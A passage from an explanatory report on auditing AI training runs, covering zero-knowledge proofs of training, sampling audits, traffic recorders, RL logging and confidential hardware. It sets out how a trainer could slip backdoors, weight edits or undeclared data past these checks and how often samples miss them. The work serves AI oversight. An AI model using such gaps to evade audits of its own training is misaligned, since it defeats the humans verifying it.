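The auditor first reduces the claim about all of C to a claim about one number. The auditor picks a random number u, multiplies the first row of C by 1 − u and the second by u, and adds the results. The auditor then combines the two entries of that row in the same way, using a second random number v. If u is 3 and v is 2, the combined row is −2 × (19, 22) + 3 × (43, 50) = (91, 106), and combining its entries gives −1 × 91 + 2 × 106 = 121.

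If the product is right, the same mixing must work on A and B. Mixing the rows of A gives (7, 8), mixing the columns of B gives (7, 9), and 7 × 7 + 8 × 9 is indeed 121. For matrices this small the auditor could stop here. But if A had 4,096 columns, the sum would have 4,096 terms, so the protocol shortens it:

1. The trainer sends a formula, g(X) = 49 + 21X + 2X², whose value at X = 0 is the first term of the sum, 49, and at X = 1 the second, 72.
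2. The auditor checks that 49 + 72 = 121.
3. The auditor picks another random number, say 5, and calculates g(5) = 204.
4. The trainer mixes (7, 8) in the proportions that 5 gives, −4 and 5, and gets 12. The same mix of (7, 9) gives 17.
5. The auditor checks that 12 × 17 = 204.

Suppose the trainer has changed the 50 in C to 51. The mixed value of C becomes 127, so the trainer needs a formula whose values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to 127, such as 52 + 21X + 2X². At X = 5 this formula gives 207, but A and B still give 204. Two different quadratic formulas agree for at most two values of X. The auditor picks X from a range about as large as the prime, so a false formula almost never passes the check.

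The protocol takes 12 rounds for 4,096 terms because each round halves the number that remain. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion products, while the trainer's work on the proof grows only with the number of entries in the two matrices, which is 34 million.

The auditor must still know that 12 and 17 come from the committed A and B. An ordinary hash can't show this, because 12 is a mixture of A's entries. The trainer therefore uses a commitment scheme in which adding the commitments to two numbers gives a commitment to their sum. The auditor combines the commitments to A's entries in the same proportions as the mixture, and the trainer proves that the result is a commitment to 12. Random masks hide the values that would otherwise leak information about the matrices. The auditor doesn't have to be present, because the trainer can derive each "random" number from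 a hash of everything sent so far.

### Lookup tables for the other functions

A network also uses functions that don't reduce to a few additions and multiplications, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For each such function, the trainer and auditor agree on a public table of every valid input-output pair, and the trainer proves that each pair used in the run appears in it.

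Take a ReLU table with the pairs (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The auditor picks a random multiplier, say 3, and turns each pair into one number by adding three times the output to the input. The table becomes −1, 0, 4 and 8. If the network used (1, 1) twice and (2, 2) once, the trainer has the numbers 4, 4 and 8, and commits to how often each table entry occurs. The auditor then picks another random number β and checks that

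Σ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ)

where the sᵢ are the numbers used, the tⱼ are the table's entries and mⱼ is how often each occurs. With β = 2, both sides are 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/10. If the trainer had claimed that ReLU turns 2 into 0, the third number would be 2 instead of 8, and the left side would become 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/4. Counts fixed before β was known would match that only by a rare accident. Both sides are sums, so sum-check can prove them too.

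Some functions have too many possible inputs for one table. Softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, needs exponentials, but these can be split by digit into factors that each need only a smaller table. For example, e^(−2.34) is e^(−2) × e^(−0.3) × e^(−0.04). *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses five tables of 65,536 entries each.

These functions account for a much larger share of the work in a proof than in ordinary computing. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) timed the operations of four language models in *zkLLMPoT* and found that softmax accounted for 56 to 64 per cent of the proving time. The matrix products in the models' ordinary layers took only 4 to 6 of the 41 to 59 seconds.

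### Folding many steps into one proof

Proving each step of a 10,000-step run separately would produce 10,000 proofs. The trainer can combine them because checking a proof is itself a computation that can be proved. Suppose one proof shows that step 1 leads from weights W₀ to W₁, and another that step 2 leads from W₁ to W₂. A short program checks both proofs and confirms that their commitments to W₁ match. The trainer then proves that the program accepted them, and this new proof can replace the other two. Fourteen rounds of such pairing reduce 10,000 proofs to one.

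In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, this folding took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs. Each step's proof was about 220 KB, so 10,000 of them would have totaled 2.2 GB. The final proof for a whole run was 4.1 MB, and a laptop checked it in 0.18 seconds.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that extends a single proof after every training step. The trainer doesn't have to decide beforehand how long to train, and the size of the proof and the time to check it don't depend on the number of steps.

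### How long the proofs take

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) applied these proofs to logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. zkDL, announced the same year (IACR, 2023), proved single training steps of a 16-layer network. Kaizen (2024) introduced proofs that cover a whole training run.

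The next systems, VeriLoRA (which Liao and colleagues first called zkLoRA) and the one in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, prove only LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights, most of the model, frozen. In the table, the figures for Garg and colleagues and for Kaizen come from a comparison by Liang and colleagues, except Kaizen's hardware, which comes from *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025). All other figures come from the systems' own papers. A dash marks a missing figure.

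| System | Model | Hardware | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garg and colleagues (2023) | Logistic regression, 1,000 weights | – | 600 s | 350 MB | 30 s |
| zkDL (2023) | 16 layers, 200 million weights | – | under 60 s per step | under 20 KB per step | – |
| Kaizen (2024) | VGG-11, 10 million weights | Xeon processors, 512 GB of memory | 882 s per step | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s |
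| VeriLoRA (2025) | LoRA, 13 billion weights | One A100 GPU, 80 GB | 249 s per step | – | 3.7 s |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) | LoRA, size not reported | 2–4 GPUs, 80 GB each | 17–31 s per step | 4.1 MB | 0.18 s |

Commitments add substantial time in some of these systems. In the slowest VeriLoRA tests, they took another 554 seconds per step, over twice as long as the proof itself, and were 233 MB in size. In Garg and colleagues' system, the commitment took about an hour.

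Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove one training step of VGG-11. At that rate, proving 18,000 steps, the number in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, would take about six months. VGG-11 is an image classifier with less than a tenth as many weights as that GPT-2 model. Each Kaizen step also covers only 16 images, so 18,000 steps would go through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 less than six times, while Jia and colleagues' classifiers went through them 200 times.

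The best recent measurements of a training proof come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, which tested VeriLoRA on an 80 GB A100 in November 2026. With one text of 2,048 tokens, a fine-tuning step of the 13-billion-weight model took 327 seconds to prove and 46.9 seconds to check. Even with a text of 64 tokens, checking took 12.8 seconds, over three times as long as in Liao and colleagues' own test.

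For a 7-billion-weight model and the same 2,048 tokens, the proof took 253 seconds, about 11,000 times as long as the step itself. A fine-tuning job of 10,000 such steps would take about four minutes to run and 29 days to prove. If the same ratio held for pretraining, proving a one-day run would take 30 years on the same hardware. Because all the intermediate weights are known after the run, the trainer could split the proving among many machines, but the total computation would stay the same.

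Part of the slowdown occurs because proofs like VeriLoRA's use numbers of about 256 bits. Training chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, so their fastest circuits usually sit idle during these proofs.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports much lower times but, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, does not report the size of its model. Its standard set-up used 64 texts per step, while VeriLoRA's used one. If the 16.8 seconds covers all 64 texts, each took about a thousandth as long as in the 7-billion-weight test. The difference could come from a great advance or a very small model, so the figure is weak evidence about large models.

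Proofs that a finished model gave a certain answer are improving faster than proofs of training. The company Attestable reports proving 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights on a single H100, using 8-bit integers for the matrix products. A proof of training must also cover the gradients and the optimizer.

### A proof about a different computation

The step on example B took the weight from 2.6 to 2.12 in ordinary arithmetic, while the fixed-point version above gave 2.1. Both results are correct under their own rules, but a proof of the fixed-point computation establishes nothing exact about a model whose weight is 2.12.

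The same gap affects real models. Developers train in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and lets the decimal point move. In the systems that *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* examined, the trainer converts the model to fixed-point or whole numbers and repeats the whole computation for the proof.

A trainer can close the gap by releasing the fixed-point model, since the proof then covers the weights that people use. Melissaris and colleagues found this practical for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Their fixed-point version came within 1 per cent of the usual accuracy on three datasets. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the change of arithmetic raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3 per cent, which is a modest loss for a fine-tuned model. Pretraining a frontier model this way would mean doing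 the whole run without the chips' normal arithmetic.

The trainer might instead release the floating-point model and argue that it is close enough to the proven one. This fails for a long run because small differences grow, as they did in Jia and colleagues' whole-run replays. Proving each step from its recorded checkpoint keeps the differences small, but the auditor must again allow the tolerance that forgers exploited.

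*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* builds a tolerance into the proof. It approximates softmax and allows each weight to differ from the exact result by a declared amount. The paper acknowledges that loose tolerances weaken the guarantee. A cryptographic proof would show with near certainty that every weight stayed within its limits, but an edit within those limits would pass.

These proofs would be better suited to models trained in whole numbers from the start, an approach Donaghy and colleagues used for the matrix products of OPEN-1B. Theoretical work, such as *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026), is also adapting the proofs to inexact arithmetic.

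### What a valid proof leaves open

If the arithmetic matches, a proof of the whole training run shows more than any amount of spot checking. It shows that the declared algorithm, applied to the committed data, produces the committed final weights from the committed starting weights. Training on an undeclared document or editing the weights directly at any point in the run would make the proof fail.

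The proof doesn't verify the starting point. Both LoRA systems take the original model as given, so they don't rule out a backdoor already in it. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) warn of a similar problem with randomness in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*: a trainer who chooses the random seed can bias the model even if every later step is correct. Taking the seed from the auditor or a public rule would limit this.

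Secrecy also prevents an auditor from searching the data for poisoned documents. The trainer can instead prove selected facts about the data. Melissaris and colleagues suggest proving that a dataset excludes certain protected content. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* enforces quotas, such as a limit on the share of medical texts. Hiding which texts went into each batch added only about 6 per cent to the proving time. But a quota depends on labels that the trainer attached to the texts, and an auditor can't ask about a trigger phrase they haven't thought of.

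The mathematical guarantee applies to the protocol, but the software that implements it can have flaws. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes a public version of zkLLM, a system for proving that a model produced a given answer. Someone could change only the weights and the proof would still pass, because the code didn't tie the proof to the weights' values. Melissaris and colleagues also found gaps in earlier proofs of training and inference that would let a provider cheat. An auditor who relies on a proof needs experts to examine the program that checks it.

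### Proofs that skip the training steps

Most of the computation goes into proving thousands of updates, so some researchers instead prove a fact about the finished model. Tan and colleagues prove that the model is close to the best possible one for the committed data. This works for models whose training is a convex problem, meaning that the loss has a single valley.

The one-weight model shows why the trainer doesn't need to prove each training step. Its total loss on examples A and B is (w − 5)² + (2w − 4)², which is lowest at w = 2.6. The slope of the loss is 10w − 26, so its size is ten times the distance from 2.6. If the trainer submits 2.59, the slope is −0.1, so the weight is 0.01 away from the best one. The trainer has to prove only that slope, however many steps the training took.

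For such models this is a strong check against secret alteration, because the result must be within 0.01 of the optimum for the declared data, however the trainer produced it. It also removes most of the advantage of choosing a seed, which is one of Tan and colleagues' main reasons for the design. But it doesn't work for language models, because training a deep network can end at many different points and nobody can compute a single best one for comparison.

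Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT, from October 2026, does handle language models, by proving how well they perform. The audit goes like this:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss on a text or a safety score, and the range of acceptable results.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts, which the trainer could not have prepared for.
4. The trainer runs the model on them and proves the result without showing the weights.

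Generating the proof for a text of 512 tokens on an A100 takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion weights. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. For the smaller models, the proof is 17 to 20 MB. Committing to the weights takes 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models and roughly half an hour for 13 billion weights, but the trainer does that only once.

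The researchers calculated these times by adding up the times for the main operations, which they measured separately on made-up numbers and estimated for some other sizes. They did not time a complete proof of a real model. But the proof time doesn't depend on how long the model trained, which makes this approach far more practical for large models than proving every update.

However, proving how well a model performs does not prove which data it was trained on. Liang and colleagues cite research in which further training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor could confirm a drop like that, but it could have come from the declared medical papers, a different set of papers or a stolen hospital archive. A backdoored model could also pass, like those that standard tests missed in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Liang and colleagues say that the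 certificate does not guarantee a model's origin.

An auditor could get some evidence about the data by asking for zero-knowledge proofs of the model's losses at every checkpoint. Choi and colleagues' memorization test, which would miss added data, needs only the losses on sampled documents, so the trainer could keep the weights secret, though the auditor would see the documents. A 1 per cent sample of one GPT-2 segment is about 9,600 texts of 512 tokens. Liang and colleagues estimate 15.7 seconds per proof for a model of about that size. At one proof per text, a set of losses would take 42 hours on one GPU, and the test needs four sets per segment.

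## Proposals for proving a frontier-scale run

Proving every operation in a large training run would take far too long, but an auditor could ask for proofs of a few randomly chosen operations. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a design based on this idea for models the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Nobody has built it, and most of the cost figures are estimates.

### From commitment to proof

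The audit would go like this:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes one hash covering the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. The auditor picks a secret random number and publishes a commitment to it.
2. At every step, the trainer hashes six sets of intermediate results in each layer, including the layer's input and output, and adds the hashes to a chain.
3. A device owned by the auditor reads the traffic between the trainer's machines and hashes it.
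4. After training, the auditor signs the end of the chain, which fixes the record, and then reveals the random number. This number determines which steps, layers and values the trainer has to prove.
5. The trainer reloads the stored weights, reruns the chosen steps and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the chosen values follow from the committed weights and data and match the hashes.

The trainer fails the audit if the data behind any chosen value is missing. The trainer doesn't produce the hashes, so the record of an invented run would have to match the traffic that crossed the cables.

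Before the first step, the trainer also proves one complete training step on documents the auditor picks from the committed dataset. This ties the committed procedure to a real computation, but like earlier proofs of training, it doesn't show where the starting weights came from. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave that to a future extension.

The training procedure also stays secret. The auditor can infer only the number of layers and the model's approximate size. This secrecy protects the trainer's designs but prevents the auditor from checking the procedure for suspicious instructions. The format allows only a fixed list of operations, so a trainer would have fewer ways to cheat than in ordinary code.

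### Checking the chips' own arithmetic

This design would check the arithmetic the chips actually did, multiplying bfloat16 numbers and adding in 32 bits, rather than a fixed-point version of it.

Suppose a chip keeps three digits and rounds 1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088 to 5.61. The proof can write this in whole numbers: 123 × 456 = 100 × 561 − 12. Because the remainder, −12, lies between −50 and 50, 561 is the correct rounding. The real proof does this in binary and also checks the exponent, which sets the position of the binary point. Each multiplication and the addition that follows it together take about 90 equations. For functions of a single 16-bit number, a table of 65,536 entries covers every possible input.

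The proof has to add the numbers in the same order as the chip. This rules out the sum-check shortcut, which mixes the rows of a matrix and would round differently. Instead, the trainer has to prove each sampled entry of a matrix product in full. In Llama 3.1 405B, one entry is typically a sum of 16,384 products, and proving it takes about 1.5 million equations. For a text of 2,048 tokens, one such matrix has 33.6 million entries, and the proof covers 4,605, or about one in 7,300.

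Sampling every matrix product in a training step this way would take an estimated seven hours on 1,024 GPUs. On the same assumptions, proving every multiplication in that step would take those GPUs about seven years.

The seven-hour figure is for only 2,048 tokens and assumes that each GPU can prove a million equations per second, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues admit may be optimistic. Each entry of a weight's gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, so larger batches need longer proofs. With the 491,520-token batches that Choi and colleagues used for GPT-2, the proof would take about eight times as long. Frontier batches can be larger still, although the auditor could also sample parts of a batch.

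### Estimated cost and timetable

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving a $100 million training run would add $2 million to $10 million to its cost. Most of that, $1.6 million to $8.2 million, is the cost of making the chips' arithmetic reproducible, which they estimated from tests with a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs. Hashing adds $0.5 million to $1.5 million, assuming a more efficient program than the one they tested. The total excludes the auditor's recording devices.

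The proofs themselves account for only about $326,000, on the assumption that the auditor asks for this mixture over a run of 100,000 steps:

| What each proof samples | Number of proofs | Estimated cost of each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One operation | 10,000 | $12 |
| One layer, forwards or backwards | 500 | $60 |
| Six consecutive layers | 100 | $360 |
| A whole step | 10 | $14,000 |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for custom verification chips. They list thirteen open problems, the riskiest of which is proving the backward pass, which computes the gradients, in the chips' own arithmetic. Nobody has done this for a full language model, and the first goal is a model with a million weights. If it is impossible, the whole protocol will need a new design.

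*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar combination of network recorders and random sampling. It proposes evaluating the evidence on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" in case they mature.

### The 500,000-fold estimate

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) roughly estimates that the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for inference, the running of a finished model, is about 500,000 times the ordinary computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite this figure as an estimate for training, and an overhead of 2 to 10 per cent seems impossible beside it. Baker and colleagues took a system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight model and assumed that the pass covered one token. The same model normally processes 668 tokens per second, and 803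 × 668 is about 536,000.

But the 803 seconds covered 2,048 tokens, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. At 0.39 seconds per token, the overhead drops to about 260 times, which is within the paper's measured range of 249 to 341 times for one layer of a 7-billion-weight model. Training is harder to prove, so the overhead of about 11,000 times for a fine-tuning step is a better starting point for comparison.

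Most of the remaining gap comes from sampling. Earlier systems prove all the arithmetic in a step, while this design proves a few thousand entries per matrix and skips most steps. Both kinds of sampling are necessary. Even with sampled entries, proving all 100,000 steps at $14,000 each would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training.

The design also relies on hints, which are results that the trainer's GPUs compute at normal speed and the proof system only checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that earlier systems use hints too, so hints make the proof feasible but don't explain why it would take so much less work than those systems.

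The two figures also measure different things. The 500,000 compares the work of proving with that of computing, while the 2 to 10 per cent is mostly the overhead of keeping a record that the auditor can sample later.

### What the samples can miss

Sampling the entries of a matrix follows the same arithmetic as spot-checking training steps. With 4,605 samples, the chance of missing every wrong entry is about one in 10²⁰ if 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, and one in 100 if 0.1 per cent are wrong. A single wrong entry among 33.6 million would go undetected more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

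The auditor's sample also has to include a false step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that if 1 per cent of the steps are false, a sample of 1,000 has only a 0.004 per cent chance of missing them all. But they put the cost of 500 to 1,000 full-step proofs at $7 million to $14 million. The $326,000 mixture includes only ten full-step proofs, which would have a 9.6 per cent chance of including a false step. The mixture's cheaper proofs improve the odds, but each covers only one operation or a few layers.

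If only one step in 100,000 is false, 1,000 full-step proofs have a 1 per cent chance of covering it. Whether a proof that covers the false step would expose it depends on what was falsified. An undeclared document of 1,680 tokens in a batch of 491,520 tokens changes 0.34 per cent of the inputs, so 4,605 samples would almost certainly detect it. In a batch of 16 million tokens, the same number of samples would have about a 38 per cent chance of detecting it.

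A direct edit to the weights is easier to hide. Suppose a trainer plants a trigger by changing 10,000 weights in a matrix of 268 million. If the auditor checks 4,605 of the updated weights, the chance of finding at least one changed weight is 16 per cent. The auditor also has to pick the right step, which has a 1 per cent chance, so the overall chance of detecting the edit is about 0.16 per cent. Proofs of later steps would all pass. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this limit and describe their audit as "detection-grade".

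Auditors must also account for chips that occasionally produce wrong results without reporting an error, about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A run of this size takes about 10 million GPU-hours, so an honest record could contain 100 to 1,000 such errors. A sample of 1,000 steps would then include roughly one to ten faulty ones. An auditor who rejects every mismatch may fail an honest trainer, but one who excuses mismatches as hardware faults gives a dishonest trainer the same excuse. Distinguishing hardware faults from cheating is one of the thirteen open problems.

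The design is much better at catching large lies than small ones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mainly want to enforce limits on total training computation, which some laws use to decide which models to regulate. If a trainer uses ten times as much data as declared, nine steps in ten will contain undeclared data, and checking two random steps will find some of it 99 per cent of the time. They estimate that such an audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000. The audit would offer almost no protection against a backdoor that needs 250 documents.

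### What the traffic recorder cannot see

The recorder sits on the cables between machines, so it misses data exchanged inside them. A large training machine typically contains eight GPUs connected by faster internal links. When a trainer splits individual layers among those GPUs, as frontier developers often do, the auditor has no independent record of the traffic between them. That traffic is also difficult to make reproducible, and the cost estimate doesn't include the extra time this could take.

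The recorder also cannot verify that the data it receives is correct. If a trainer edits the weights on one machine and the machines then exchange them as usual, the recorder and the trainer will both hash the edited weights, so their records will match. The recorder is useful for showing that a computation took place and for counting steps, since each step requires the machines to exchange data.

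Even matching the two records is an unsolved problem. The software that moves data between GPUs may split it, reorder it and send partial sums, in a format that changes with the software's settings. The auditor needs a reliable way to find, say, the output of layer 5 in that stream. The device must also hash at least 400 gigabits per second. In November 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reported no known published design that commits to a model's data as it crosses the network.

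### Which training runs are covered

The design covers only the pretraining of dense models, in which every weight helps to process every token. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, where a small router network sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion per token. The router selects these parts during the run, so the trainer would also have to commit to the selections, and the proof would have to show that the router made them.

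The design also excludes reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest committing to the random seeds so that the trainer can reproduce each of the model's answers. They would start with mathematics and coding tasks, where a fixed rule can score the answers. Training across several data centres is a third gap, since different organisations may control the links between them and the auditor may not be able to put a recorder on every link.

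They regard all these as extensions that need no new design, and note that pretraining is still the largest single block of training computation. But their main example, Llama 3.1 405B, dates from 2024, and the two other recent models they name, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, are mixtures of experts. Leading developers often keep their architectures secret, so outsiders can't calculate the share of frontier training that qualifies. It is probably small, because a qualifying run would have to train a dense model in one data centre without reinforcement learning.

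Even for a dense model, the proof would cover only pretraining. A trainer could still add a backdoor during fine-tuning, which Souly and colleagues did with only about 100 poisoned examples.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

A version of sum-check that tolerated rounding would let the trainer prove whole matrix products instead of sampled entries. In ordinary sum-check, any discrepancy exposes a false formula. An auditor who allows for rounding has to ignore small discrepancies, so a dishonest trainer can try to shrink the error a little in each round until it is small enough to be ignored. According to *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Bitan and colleagues showed in 2026 how to limit this shrinking for a single sum but left the problem open for whole computations.

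The later paper, from November 2026, extends the method to computations with many layers of additions and multiplications. Its guarantee uses two error limits, a small one Δ₀ and a larger one Δ. The auditor always accepts an honest proof of a result within Δ₀ of the exact answer. If the result is more than Δ away, the auditor accepts with probability at most ε, which the parties choose in advance. The guarantee doesn't cover results in between.

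To stop a cheat from shrinking the error unnoticed, the auditor picks random points on the unit circle, which consists of the complex numbers at distance 1 from zero. Let f be the difference between the cheat's formula and the true one, D its degree and M its largest size on the circle. If the auditor picks r from N evenly spaced points, then for any α between 0 and 1

P(|f(r)| ≤ αM) ≤ D(α^(1/D) + 1/N)

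For a quadratic formula and a large N, the chance that f shrinks to a ten-thousandth of M or less is at most about 2 per cent.

The shrinkage can compound over many rounds, so the honest trainer's numbers must be extremely precise. A sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. If the auditor allows for a 10,000-fold reduction in each round, the final check must detect an error 10⁴⁸ times smaller than the original, which takes about 48 extra decimal digits. Bfloat16 numbers have only two or three. The precision the paper's proof requires also grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, and a training run is a very deep computation because each step builds on the last.

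The trainer would therefore have to redo the work in much more precise arithmetic, and the proof would apply to the exact result, which the chips never computed. As with fixed-point proofs, the auditor would have to check short stretches of training and accept a tolerance for each, so an edit smaller than Δ could still pass.

The paper is theoretical and gives no timings. In its zero-knowledge version, the amount of data exchanged grows nearly in proportion to the secret input, which for Llama 3.1 405B would include about 810 GB of weights.

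Approximate sum-check might be useful sooner in the sampling design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a shortcut of this kind could reduce the main overhead of the proofs there by a factor of 10 to 100. The shortcut would need commitments that work with approximate numbers and an error limit tight enough to distinguish rounding from deliberate changes, and they list both as unsolved.

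## Training that happens outside the record

Even a perfect proof of a training run covers only that run. It shows that one sequence of training steps leads to the weights, but the trainer may have done other training before or after that run, or on other machines.

### Before, after and beside the run

A trainer could hide the use of forbidden data by training on it first and declaring the resulting weights as the starting weights. Certified starting weights prevent this in pretraining. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so the auditor also needs that model's training record, and the record of any earlier model it was built on, back to random weights.

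The trainer could instead take one more step after the record ends, from 2.12 to 2.3, and put 2.3 into service. Or a separate team could train another model in parallel, and the company could show the auditor the clean model while customers use the other one. In both cases the record is accurate, but it describes a different model from the one in use.

Developers also change most models after pretraining. The hashes that Donaghy and colleagues published for OPEN-1B end at the final checkpoint, so they don't cover any fine-tuning done after that. Each later stage needs its own record, which must begin with the exact weights the previous stage produced.

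Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them. If a trainer averages a weight of 2.12 with a weight of 3 from an undocumented model, the result is 2.56. The auditor can quickly check the average, but the merged model contains whatever the undocumented model learned.

In distillation, a trainer teaches one model to imitate the answers of another, called the teacher. The trainer can declare those answers as the training data, and a replay will match. But the record doesn't cover the teacher's own training data, and the teacher's answers may pass on abilities that came from forbidden data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists distillation and fine-tuning among the loopholes in laws that apply only above a set amount of training computation.

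### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task (a rollout), a program scores the attempt (the reward), and an update makes high-scoring rollouts more likely.

Nobody can hash the rollouts before the run, but the trainer can commit in advance to the starting weights, the tasks, the scoring programs and a rule for choosing random seeds. During the run, the trainer can then log the following for each rollout:

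1. A hash of the weights that produced it
2. The task and the random seed
3. The full text, including anything that a tool or website returned
4. The reward
5. The update that used it

The tasks can be treated much like a dataset. In *Train What You Deploy* (2026), researchers training a coding agent ran all 14,601 task environments before training and marked the faulty 6.9 per cent as invalid. They then fixed the order of the training tasks and held out 100 others for evaluation. An auditor would also have to read the scoring programs, because a line that gives extra reward for a certain phrase could plant a backdoor without any suspicious text in the tasks.

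The seeds matter because a trainer could generate 1,000 genuine rollouts and log only the 50 that push the weights in a desired direction. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem in *INTELLECT-2* when they trained a model with 32 billion weights using rollouts from strangers' computers. They calculated each seed from the worker's address, the step number and the number of submissions so far, which stopped workers from picking easy tasks. An auditor would want a similar rule for the random choice of each token.

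Generating rollouts takes most of the time in reinforcement learning, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), so generating them all again would take about as long as the original run. An auditor with the logged text can check it faster, because a model generates text one token at a time but can process a finished text all at once. In INTELLECT-2, workers submitted short fingerprints of the model's internal values, which slowed generation by about 1 per cent. A validator recomputed these values from the finished text up to 100 times faster than the workers had generated it.

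Suppose a training step takes ten minutes, eight of them spent generating rollouts. Replaying the whole step also takes ten minutes. With the shortcut, an auditor could check the rollouts in as little as five seconds, then repeat the update in two minutes.

The shortcut shows that the declared model processed the text, but not that the model would have written it. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore also look for improbable choices, such as an answer that stops where the model gave stopping a probability of 10 per cent or less. This catches careless substitutions, but not a trainer who selects among plausible rollouts. Their system also relies on the honesty of the validator and of the machines that update the weights, and an auditor of a frontier developer can't assume either.

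With known seeds and exact arithmetic, the auditor could recompute every choice of token. Exact arithmetic used to make this kind of training much slower. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, a run with a 1.7-billion-weight model was 2.4 times slower when the program that generated text and the program that trained on it had to match to the last bit. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same exact match on models with 30 and 35 billion weights, with each step taking 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as normal. The paper's system, Unimatch, has each GPU compute complete results where possible, which leaves no partial sums to add. Where GPUs must add partial sums, Unimatch converts them to integers, much as OPEN-1B used integers for its matrix products.

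The two programs matched even though they divided the work among GPUs differently, which is encouraging for an auditor who has fewer GPUs than the trainer. But the test compared probabilities within one system, and an audit would also need matching gradients, perhaps on another type of chip. Developers have their own reason to adopt exact arithmetic, because without it the same training recipe collapsed and accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 34.3 to 2.2 per cent.

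The auditor also needs the weights that generated each rollout, but INTELLECT-2's relay servers kept only the latest five versions. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a scheme that ties rollouts to their checkpoint with fingerprints, which are much smaller than the weights. They take four bytes per token, or 40 GB for ten billion tokens. Recomputing a fingerprint still requires the checkpoint, so the trainer has to keep every version or be able to recreate it exactly.

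Traces in the finished model are a poor substitute for such a log. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tests whether a trainer used a particular task and notes that tasks the model could already do well often leave only a weak trace.

### Sealed hardware

AFTUNE checks fine-tuning inside a trusted execution environment, an enclave that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware signs a statement of which software it loaded, using a key that traces back to the chipmaker. In an attested training run, the statement could record the program's hash, the data and starting weights it read, and the final weights it produced, so the auditor would not need to replay the run.

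Aguirre and Millet built AICert, a prototype that uses a security chip found in most servers to link the hashes of fine-tuning code and data to the hash of the resulting weights. In 2024 it worked only with public data on rented Microsoft machines, and no outsider had audited it.

Sealing also slows the computer down, mostly because the chips must encrypt the data they exchange. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared sealed and ordinary runs on one machine with eight B200 GPUs:

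| Task | Cost of sealing |
| --- | --- |
| Training a dense model, 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 13% more time per step |
| The same model, 8-bit | 24% more time per step |
| Training a mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 11% more time per step |
| Serving a mixture of experts, 229 billion weights | about 3% less output |

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports larger losses of 13 to 27 per cent when serving models on the newer B300, although changing one software setting recovered more than half of the loss in one test. Both pairs of authors work for confidential computing companies.

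This overhead would be tolerable for an audit, but frontier training needs thousands of GPUs spread across many machines. Such clusters rely on direct transfers between GPUs and the network, which sealed mode blocks. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across machines. Yin and Wang point out that the signed statement doesn't cover the software that controls the switches between GPUs.

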